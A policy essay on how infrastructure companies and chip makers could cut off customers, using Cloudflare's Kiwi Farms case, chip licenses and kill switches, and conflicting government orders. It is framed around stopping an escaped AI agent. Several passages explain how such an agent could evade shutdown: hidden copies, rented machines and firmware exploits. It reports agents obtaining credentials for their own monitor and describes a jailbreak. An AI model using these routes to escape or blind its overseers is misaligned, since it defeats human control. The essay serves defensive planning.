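Infrastructure companies sometimes cut off a customer without waiting for a court order. Cloudflare did so to the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017, the message board 8chan in 2019 and the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. None of these cases involved AI, but they show how a company makes such a decision under pressure and what happens when the customer can move to another provider.

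### Why losing Cloudflare can take a site down

Cloudflare made the three sites load faster and protected them from DDoS attacks, in which someone floods a server with junk traffic until real visitors can't get through. It did not host any of them. When Cloudflare withdraws from a site, attacks reach the site's own server directly.

A small attack is often enough to take a site offline. Cloudflare estimates that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server, and nearly all the attacks it sees are fairly small by its standards. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), a study of the Kiwi Farms case, reports that anyone with $10 can hire an attacker. The site's host may then disconnect it. *August 27 TCRF DDoS Attack Postmortem* (Xkeeper, 2026) describes how the hosting company Linode disconnected a video game wiki because the traffic aimed at it was affecting Linode's other customers.

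Cloudflare's cutoffs worked partly because other people were ready to attack the sites illegally. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, writes that the first requests to drop the site came from hackers who wanted to attack it.

### Three decisions

The Daily Stormer helped organize the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, and then published an article attacking Heather Heyer, a counter-protester who died there. Morris (2017) reports that GoDaddy and then Google revoked the site's domain registration. Cloudflare stopped serving the site within a week of the rally. Prince said he did this because the site's staff had claimed that Cloudflare secretly agreed with them. Gizmodo reports that he told employees the decision was his alone. It found the site on Cloudflare's network that morning and gone later the same day.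 The site had moved to a Russian host, but Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service* reports that it went down once it lost Cloudflare's protection. It soon came back behind one of Cloudflare's competitors, which advertised that it did not respond to legal process.

Cloudflare decided faster in 2019. On August 3 a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, apparently just after posting a statement on 8chan. The next day Cloudflare announced it would drop the forum at midnight Pacific time, as Savov reported in *Cesspool of Hate* (2019). Prince gave a broader reason this time in *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, where he concedes that the forum may not have broken the letter of the law but calls it "lawless by design" and blames it for several deaths. Voxility, a network and hosting company, also banned 8chan. Prince predicted the forum would return,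 and it did about three months later as 8kun.

The Kiwi Farms case began on August 5, 2022, when a member of the forum falsely told police in London, Ontario, that Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian trans activist, had committed murders and was planning more. The report brought armed officers to her home. Forum members continued to harass her, and on August 22 she launched a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare and other companies drop the site. Cloudflare said nothing for days, then suggested on August 31 that it would not give in, according to The Star's *Cloudflare hints it won’t cut ties to site linked to harassment* (2022). It blocked Kiwi Farms on September 3, 12 days after the campaign began.

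### How Cloudflare described its own power

Prince had once seen little reason to intervene. ProPublica's *How One Major Internet Company Helps Serve Up Hate on the Web* quotes a 2013 post in which he wrote that a website "is speech. It is not a bomb." In 2017 he terminated Daily Stormer, and in the post announcing the decision he called this power dangerous because a few large networks could end up deciding what stays online. By 2019 he was suggesting that companies like his might have to take on enforcement against sites designed to ignore the law.

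Cloudflare rejected most of this in its August 31 statement. It compared its security services to a telephone line, which the phone company does not cut off when a customer says racist things, and said it had concluded that it should not have the power to withdraw those services over content. It also objected on practical grounds, because after the first two terminations many more authoritarian governments had asked it to drop human rights organizations, often quoting its own justification for those terminations.

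Three days later, Prince announced in *Blocking Kiwifarms* that threats on the forum had escalated over 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life". Cloudflare had spent two weeks reporting possible crimes to police in several countries, but the danger was growing faster than the police were responding. He said the policy of August 31 still applied and warned against treating the case as a precedent. He also complained that infrastructure companies had no mechanism for working quickly with the authorities in such an emergency.

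Prince denied that he was giving in to the campaign. This is hard to check because, by his own account, the campaign had made the forum's users more aggressive, so the pressure and the threat grew together. His explanation is still more useful for an AI emergency than the ones he gave for Daily Stormer and 8chan. An insult to the company is no basis for a rule, and "lawless" could describe many sites, but another provider could apply a test that requires a specific, imminent danger and an attempt to reach the police first.

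### What the Kiwi Farms cutoff achieved

Vu and colleagues measured the effects using all 10.1 million public posts on Kiwi Farms from 2013 to 2022, by about 59,000 users, and 4.6 million posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm. They also used 525,000 Telegram messages, 11,076 tweets from the campaign and estimates of visits to the forum's six main web addresses.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Effect on the forum |
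|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Cloudflare blocks it | Activity falls by about 20%; a Russian address still works |
| September 5 | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, drops it | The Russian address goes down |
| September 15 | DiamWall, its next protector, drops it | All addresses fail by September 18 |
| September 27 | The operator restores it | It runs steadily for almost a month |
| October 23 | Zayo, one of about 15 top-level backbone networks, blocks it | It goes down for another week |
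| October 30 | The operator restores it through other networks | It stays up, apart from short disruptions |

Cloudflare's termination of Kiwi Farms had little effect by itself. The forum declined sharply when the provider that replaced Cloudflare also withdrew, and the whole effort kept it completely offline for about 15 days. Publicity initially worked against the effort, as worldwide searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold.

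By the end of the year, posts, active users and visits on Kiwi Farms were all about half their earlier level. Most of the loss came from occasional users, 87% of whom left. About half of the most active members stayed, and they posted almost as often as before. Nearly 1,500 new users joined, and a Google tool that rates text at first scored their posts as 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as usual. Few users seem to have moved to Lolcow Farm, where activity barely changed.

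Halving activity on the harassment forum may have spared some victims, but the study can't show this because it has no data on offline harassment. The researchers also couldn't follow individual users to Lolcow Farm, where almost everyone posts anonymously. The study's traffic figures are estimates, though they tracked the researchers' own measurements well. Vu and colleagues note that activity later returned to its old level at some point before the forum moved mainly to the dark web (which requires special software to visit) in mid-2023.

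The campaigners against Kiwi Farms gave up sooner than its operator. Tweets about the campaign fell from almost 900 a day to fewer than 100 within a few weeks, while the operator was rebuilding the forum so that no one company could take it down. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) describes how the operator bought his own servers, spread the forum over several countries and wrote a substitute for Cloudflare's protection. In January 2023 he announced that the backbone networks had stopped blocking him. When Cloudflare had a global outage in November 2025, Kiwi Farms stayed online while X and ChatGPT had problems. Yen thinks most sites lack the skill or determination to do the same.

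### Would an AI system come back as easily?

In some ways an AI system is easier to stop than a website. Cloudflare could only stop protecting Kiwi Farms from attacks that might take it offline, and the site's posts stayed safe on its operator's server. A compute provider can directly stop whatever is running on a machine by switching it off. A large model also needs accelerators, which are harder to replace than an ordinary web server.

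But a website has to tell its users where to find it. The operators of Kiwi Farms posted 107 announcements on Telegram, mostly about outages and where to find the forum, and their opponents could read them too. An escaped agent has no users to keep informed, so it could rent a machine under another name and tell only its own copies. It could have done this before anyone noticed the agent. If a second copy were already running, the agent also wouldn't need the eight days that the forum's operator took to recover from the first complete outage.

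Partial success is also less useful against an AI agent than against a forum. A forum shrinks when it becomes inconvenient to visit, because casual users leave. Switching off half of an agent's copies might slow its attacks, but the remaining copies could continue them and replace the ones that were lost.

Infrastructure companies dropped Kiwi Farms one after another over seven weeks, and each gap gave the operator time to find a replacement. If an AI agent had copies running on several clouds, providers would need to identify as many of the machines as they could and isolate them at about the same time. They would also need to keep looking for new copies after public attention had moved on.

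Vu and colleagues doubt that courts could do better. They expect that a regulator seeking one order after another against each company would need months to do what the companies did in hours or days. Microsoft's lawsuits suggest that this estimate is too pessimistic when one order can cover many domain names in one country, but delay remains a problem when a customer moves between countries.

If there were few suppliers, a customer dropped by one would find it harder to switch to another, but each supplier might be more reluctant to act. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek company that issues security certificates, announced that it would revoke the certificates for Kiwi Farms' dark web site. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only one other company issued certificates for dark web sites. A cloud company with some of the only available accelerators might hesitate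 too, since refusing service could put a legitimate customer out of business.

### Cloudflare's policy now

Cloudflare still believes that infrastructure companies should generally serve customers regardless of content, especially when the service protects them from attack. The 2022 statement made exceptions for customers under sanctions and for material that is illegal in the United States, such as child sexual abuse images. Cloudflare also follows court orders against its security services, usually only in the country concerned. It tends to fight orders against its domain lookup service, saying it cannot easily limit their effect to one country. EU DisinfoLab's *Cloudflare v. Arcom* covers a current dispute of this kind, over a French order to block sanctioned Russian news outlets.

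*Keeping the Lights On*, a 2026 report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tests how the policy works in practice. ADL links users of WatchPeopleDie, a forum for videos of real killings, to at least six attacks over about two years in which 12 people died. Cloudflare began serving the forum in 2022 and still served it when the report came out. After ADL complained about The American Futurist, a white supremacist publisher, Cloudflare took action against it but later restored its service. When ADL reported two Islamic State propaganda sites, Cloudflare asked for more evidence, although its rules bar sanctioned groups.

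ADL shows that attackers used WatchPeopleDie, but not that the forum caused the attacks. Still, Cloudflare dropped 8chan on similar evidence in 2019. It now seems to require something closer to the specific threats it found on Kiwi Farms. The reversal over The American Futurist suggests that its staff do not always agree on how to apply the rules.

Cloudflare's services also support some misuse of AI. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reports that researchers named Cloudflare, Google and Proton among the dominant infrastructure providers to sites dedicated to deepfake abuse. These sites do lasting harm to the people they depict but are unlikely to meet a test based on immediate danger to life.

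That test, like the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, would probably not cover an AI agent that only stole money. If the agent's code ran on Workers, Cloudflare could instead apply its ordinary ban on hosting malware. If Cloudflare only passed traffic to the agent's website, someone would have to persuade its executives to make another exception. In 2022, persuading them to block Kiwi Farms took 12 days.

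## What chip makers can still control after a sale

Kiwi Farms could replace Cloudflare because many companies can protect a website from attack. Far fewer make the accelerators that run large AI models, so an AI system that keeps changing clouds may still run on the same maker's chips. But an accelerator in someone else's data center works without any contact with its maker, so the maker may be unable to stop the system. NVIDIA, the leading maker, can make its chips harder to maintain, refuse to sell the owner more, and require some customers to report where their chips are. Others have proposed chips that stop working unless the maker renews a license, or that the maker can switch off remotely.

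### Withholding software, parts and new chips

An accelerator needs a driver, which lets a computer's operating system use it, and firmware, which is the basic software that runs on the chip itself. Once the owner has installed them, both can normally keep running without the maker's permission. The times below are rough estimates for a cluster that is already working.

| What the maker withholds | When the cluster would feel it | Why it would probably keep running |
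|---|---|---|
| New drivers | After months, when the owner updates other software | The old driver does not expire |
| New firmware | After months, or never | The chip keeps the version it has |
| Security fixes | When someone exploits an unfixed flaw | A flaw does not usually stop the chip |
| Technical support | At the next serious fault | The owner's engineers can fix many faults themselves |
| Spare parts | Over months or years, as parts fail | The owner can move work to other machines |
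| Cloud-linked software licenses | After hours to weeks, depending on how often the software checks | Many clusters do not use such software |

Suppose one accelerator in ten fails each year and NVIDIA refuses to replace any. A cluster of 1,000 would lose about eight in the first month. An agent that needed only one eight-chip server could move to another if a chip in its server failed.

Withholding security fixes could even help a rogue agent, which might use an unpatched flaw to break out of its virtual machine. It would also leave the cluster's other customers exposed to the same flaws.

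Software licenses come closest to an off switch. NVIDIA's software for dividing one chip among several virtual machines runs on a temporary license and loses performance if it can't renew it. However, customers can run the license server on their own premises, and someone who rents a whole machine doesn't need this software.

Support gives a maker more power over equipment that needs constant expert maintenance than over accelerators, which need much less attention from their maker. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the bills now before Congress would require companies such as ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

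NVIDIA's control over future supply is probably more useful in an emergency. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators, must now give NVIDIA their customer lists before it allocates them any chips. NVIDIA has not published these requirements. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

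A neocloud waiting for its next shipment of chips would probably take a call from NVIDIA seriously at any hour. NVIDIA could therefore get a workload stopped quickly by persuading the company running it, if it knew which company to call. The customer lists might help identify that company, although an agent using a stolen account would appear under the account holder's name.

### From "no kill switches" to location checks

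In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip it designed for China to comply with American export limits. NVIDIA published a statement rejecting kill switches the following week, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the statement's author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

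Reber was addressing both China, which suspected that the chips could already be controlled remotely, and American policymakers, some of whom wanted that kind of control. NVIDIA compared a chip with a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepted optional software that customers control, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, but opposed permanent controls in the hardware.

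That December, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for monitoring and locating chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that NVIDIA would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It is free and includes health monitoring and integrity checks.

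On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which was previously optional, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center accelerators, about as many as one very large AI data center can hold. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The requirement does not contradict the 2025 statement about kill switches, since the tool can report on a chip but cannot stop it. But a neocloud that has to install the tool has less control over it than Reber's phone owner.

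Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In this method, a trusted server generally sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 124 miles per millisecond. If the reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 124 miles of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area further. An operator can delay replies to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

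Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building if there are many data centers nearby. The method also can't show who is using a chip. The signed reports work only on NVIDIA's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and a well-resourced adversary might still fake a chip's location, perhaps by copying its secret key to another machine. NVIDIA has not announced when the requirement starts or what happens to a neocloud that refuses.

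Location checks could help in an emergency if an agent were running on smuggled chips. NVIDIA's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). With a reliable location, responders would know which country's police to call. But smugglers have a strong incentive not to run the location software, and missing reports would show only that a chip had disappeared.

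### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making such checks compulsory for exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in May 2025. The original text covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security mechanisms. According to the bill, better detection of smuggling could let the government relax some export controls and allow larger shipments to partner countries. An August version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the Commerce Department one year to require location verification on covered chips before export.

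The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not answer questions about his account. Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for the newest chips.

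The bill has become less specific about the method. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a 2026 proposal to add it to the annual defense bill, would first have the government assess which mechanisms would work. According to Newsroom America, the drafted options are facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips. The first two would not require changing the hardware.

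As of December 5, 2026, the act is not law but is close to becoming law. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to add it and two other chip bills to the defense bill. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that Congress could publish the full package within days. As Faisal describes it, the act would require the Commerce Department to make rules for either tracking where exported AI chips are or monitoring inventories of them, but neither measure would stop a chip from running.

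### How an expiring license would work

A chip that needs a valid license, as the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024, would rely on digital signatures. The license issuer, which might be the chip maker or a government agency, would hold a private key that creates signatures. Every chip would contain the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

A renewal could work as follows:

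1. Before its license expires, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the issuer with its own identity number.
2. The issuer decides whether this chip should keep running.
3. If so, the issuer writes a license containing the identity number, the random number and a new time limit, and signs it.
4. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, then resets its internal timer.
5. If the timer reaches zero before a valid license arrives, the chip stops or slows to a crawl.

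The identity number prevents an owner from using one license on many chips, and the random number prevents the owner from reusing an old one. The timer has to be inside the chip because the owner could turn back the server's clock. It also has to either keep counting when the power is off or count only hours of use.

The issuer stops a chip by refusing its next license renewal. If licenses last 30 days and an emergency begins at a random moment, a chip has between 0 and 30 days left, or 15 on average. Shorter licenses would stop chips sooner but make an outage at the issuer more dangerous. The table assumes that renewals are spread evenly over time and that each chip renews at the last moment.

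| License length | Average wait before a chip stops | Chips stopped after 24 hours | Chips stopped by a six-hour outage at the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 3% | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | All | 25% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | All | All |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days. If OpenAI's chips had used 30-day licenses and the issuer had refused every renewal from the first recovered action, only about 15% of the chips would have stopped working by the last recovered action.

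A large workload might stop sooner because it needs many chips at once. If a model runs on eight chips whose licenses expire independently, the first chip stops after 3.3 days on average. The operator could keep going for weeks, though, by replacing each stopped chip with one whose license has longer to run.

The 15-day average may also be too optimistic, because a sensible owner would renew early to guard against outages. If every chip renewed halfway through its 30-day license, each would always have at least 15 days left, and 22.5 on average. An attacker could renew just before starting and have the full 30 days.

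### Switching chips off remotely

A remote off switch would be faster than an expiring license. The maker would send a signed stop command, and a connected chip could shut down within seconds. But someone who wanted to keep the chip running could block the command. Blocking messages doesn't defeat an expiring license, because a chip that receives no renewal eventually stops. A maker could combine the two methods by using short licenses for chips that can connect reliably and sending a stop command when it can't wait for a license to expire.

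With either method, the maker has to know which chips to stop. A serial number doesn't show what a chip is running, so the cloud provider would usually have to identify the machines. A provider that can do that can also pause them itself within minutes. Chip controls would therefore be most useful when a data center operator refuses to help, can't be reached, or has been locked out of its own systems by an agent. They might also work in a country whose courts or police are slow to act.

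This is the strongest argument for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning controls built into the chip. Chip makers already have some of the parts. NVIDIA's recent data center chips check firmware for the company's signature before loading it, and the newest can prove their identity. A reliable license would still need a secure timer, protection against tampering and a trusted issuer.

### Who else could use the switch?

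NVIDIA's main objection is that hackers could exploit a kill switch. If one key could authorize stop commands for every chip, anyone who stole it could shut down clouds around the world. NVIDIA points out that its products are also in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Lawmakers could limit the controls to data center accelerators, but hospitals rent those too.

A rogue AI system could itself steal control of a kill switch and turn off the computers that investigators were using to analyze its attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that was supposed to detect them.

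An expiring license is safer in this respect. Someone who stole its signing key could keep chips running but could not order them to stop. To stop them, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licenses ran out. With 30-day licenses renewed at the halfway point, the issuer would have at least 15 days to restore service, but in a real emergency it would also need at least 15 days to stop the chips by refusing renewals. A stolen signing key would also let an escaped agent renew its own licenses, so the issuer would need to keep the key in secure hardware and have several people approve its use. These approvals wouldn't slow a shutdown, since refusing a renewal requires no signature.

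NVIDIA compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project to encrypt communications while keeping a way for officials to read them. Researchers found flaws that could let people tamper with the system, and the project failed. The comparison is only partly fair. A license that controls whether a chip runs doesn't need to give anyone access to the data on it, and engineers could publish the design for outsiders to examine. But both designs concentrate great power, and Clipper had problems besides secrecy.

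Foreign customers might also buy from someone else. China questioned NVIDIA over the H20 on suspicion alone, and a confirmed switch would give China and other governments a much stronger reason to avoid American chips, especially if Washington could order the maker to use the switch. NVIDIA has less to lose in China than it did in 2025. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. Losing trust in Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia would now cost NVIDIA more, and could leave more of the world's AI running on chips without such controls.

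### Tampering and older chips

Anyone with physical access to a chip can attack its defenses directly. They might read the secret key with laboratory equipment, disturb the power supply at the moment the chip checks a license, or replace the timer. These attacks can be expensive and may destroy some chips, but a government with thousands of smuggled accelerators might think them worthwhile. An AI agent on a rented server would need a person to carry them out, unless it found a firmware flaw it could exploit through software. Such a flaw could let attackers disable the controls on every chip with the same firmware until the owner installed the maker's fix, which an owner who wanted to escape the controls would not do.

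Chips already in use are a bigger problem in the near term. A maker could write new firmware that adds a license check to some of them, but the owners could keep the old version. Suppose every new accelerator had a working control from tomorrow, the world's AI computing power doubled each year, and no old chips were retired. Half of that power would still lack the control after one year, and an eighth after three. By then, most very large training runs would be unable to avoid the control, but an escaped agent might need only one uncontrolled server.

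## Conflicting orders from different governments

A large cloud company has customers, staff and data centers in many countries, and any of those countries may give it orders. One government can order a cutoff that another forbids, or demand data that another protects. A government may also want to cut off only some of a service's users. If the company can't tell which users those are, it has to cut off all of them. The American statutes that protect companies for obeying orders don't solve this problem, because they don't bind courts in Germany or India.

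### Cutoffs that another country opposes

On July 18, 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on the main refinery of Nayara Energy, an Indian company. According to WorldECR (2025), it did so mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email, Teams accounts and other services. S&P Global reports that Nayara also lost access to its own data. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its network of fuel stations.

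According to Rediff (2025), Microsoft suspended Nayara's services on Monday, July 28. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to resume service, and the court notified Microsoft of the petition the same day. Microsoft restored all services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. The court then closed the case but told Nayara it could return if the problem recurred. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, Microsoft said it was still discussing the matter with European officials.

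Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. It had a point, since an American company had cut off an Indian one because of a European rule. But Microsoft also has European subsidiaries and staff, who must obey EU sanctions. The court never decided whether the sanctions required the cutoff or ordered Microsoft to reverse it, but the prospect of a hearing may have been enough to make Microsoft restore service. If Microsoft had been suspending a dangerous AI agent, the same two days of legal pressure could have put the agent back online.

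In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. ICC staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, May 2025).

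Microsoft's account is different. In a statement later that month, Microsoft (2025) said it had never suspended its services to the court and had been in touch with the ICC throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, but it did not specify who disconnected him. In February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice president, told British MPs that the decision was the ICC's and not Microsoft's, since the court can switch its own users on and off (transcript in Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026).

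Microsoft later apologized for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarizes a report by The Register. This weakens Milward's version but does not prove the ICC staff's. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, another summary of the same report, states that Microsoft still maintains that the ICC controls its users' access. Both sides agree that Khan lost his account because of the sanctions and that the court as a whole kept its service.

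No law or court order clearly required Microsoft to keep serving the customer in either dispute. The EU's 1996 blocking statute can create that kind of conflict by forbidding European companies, including the European subsidiaries of American ones, from complying with certain foreign laws listed in its annex. The list covers American measures against Cuba and Iran, and did not include the ICC sanctions when Khan lost his email. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests.

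The EU's top court applied the statute to a network provider in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom Deutschland had ended the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch soon after the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The court held that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying an American law listed in the statute, it has to prove that it wasn't. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination after considering whether this would cause the company disproportionate losses. Those losses could have been serious for Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half of its revenue in the United States.

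### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models, and Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing both models for everyone. The models were Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners.

The order began with a warning from Amazon, an infrastructure provider that sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made the model identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something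 else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about every leading developer's models.

This account comes from unnamed people familiar with Amazon. A Reuters source also said Jassy had raised concerns, but Amazon would not confirm this, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

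The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. By 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

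Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but it can't distinguish a Canadian visiting Seattle from an American who lives there. A passport check would not have been enough either, because lawful US residents were exempt.

Anthropic had found an earlier request much easier to carry out. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that several weeks before, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did. A developer can find a named customer in its records but has no equivalent record of every user's citizenship.

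The government later solved part of this problem by changing the order. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic could check whether an organization was on the list without asking where each employee was born. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after more than 18 days. Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

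The danger probably did not justify such a broad cutoff. When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report, several weaker ones found them too. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government did not publish any evidence against it. Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the cutoff. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

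The legal basis was also weak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring export licenses, usually for chip shipments to China, but that this letter's breadth was unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, although the rule it cited covers military intelligence users in a limited set of countries. The essay also questions whether using a model counts as exporting it. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

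These arguments were of little use to Anthropic on the evening of June 12 because no court could have ruled on them before the deadline. The company complied but publicly disagreed. A customer sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what Anthropic had to do to get the models back and who would decide.

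Other governments had no say, although their citizens and companies lost the service too. The episode may also make cloud companies more careful about whom they warn. If Herrera and Nolan's sources are right, Amazon reported one flaw and expressed a general worry, and a day later its own cloud customers could not use the model. A provider that wants a narrow response can propose one in its warning, for example by naming the accounts to suspend, but it can't make the government adopt it.

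### Data that one country demands and another protects

In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails that it kept in Ireland, arguing that a US warrant did not cover emails stored abroad. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. A provider under US jurisdiction must now preserve, back up or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. Investigators generally still need a warrant for the contents of an account.

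Under the act, a provider has 14 days to ask the judge to cancel or narrow a demand for contents. It can do so only if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then applies a test based on comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws. The judge weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the provider could face abroad, the customer's and provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the data, and whether investigators could get it in a less harmful way.

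The CLOUD Act's comity test applies only to conflicts with the laws of governments that have signed an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but years of talks with the EU had not produced one by 2025. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on an older and vaguer version of the test. In a 1987 case about two French state-owned aircraft makers, the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not prevent an American court from ordering it.

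By contrast, Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes a foreign order to hand over personal data enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty that lets one country's police request evidence from another's. A company may still send the data if it has another valid ground under the GDPR, such as protecting someone's life, but regulators interpret these exceptions narrowly. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The newer Data Act also requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law. That rule would usually cover an agent's code.

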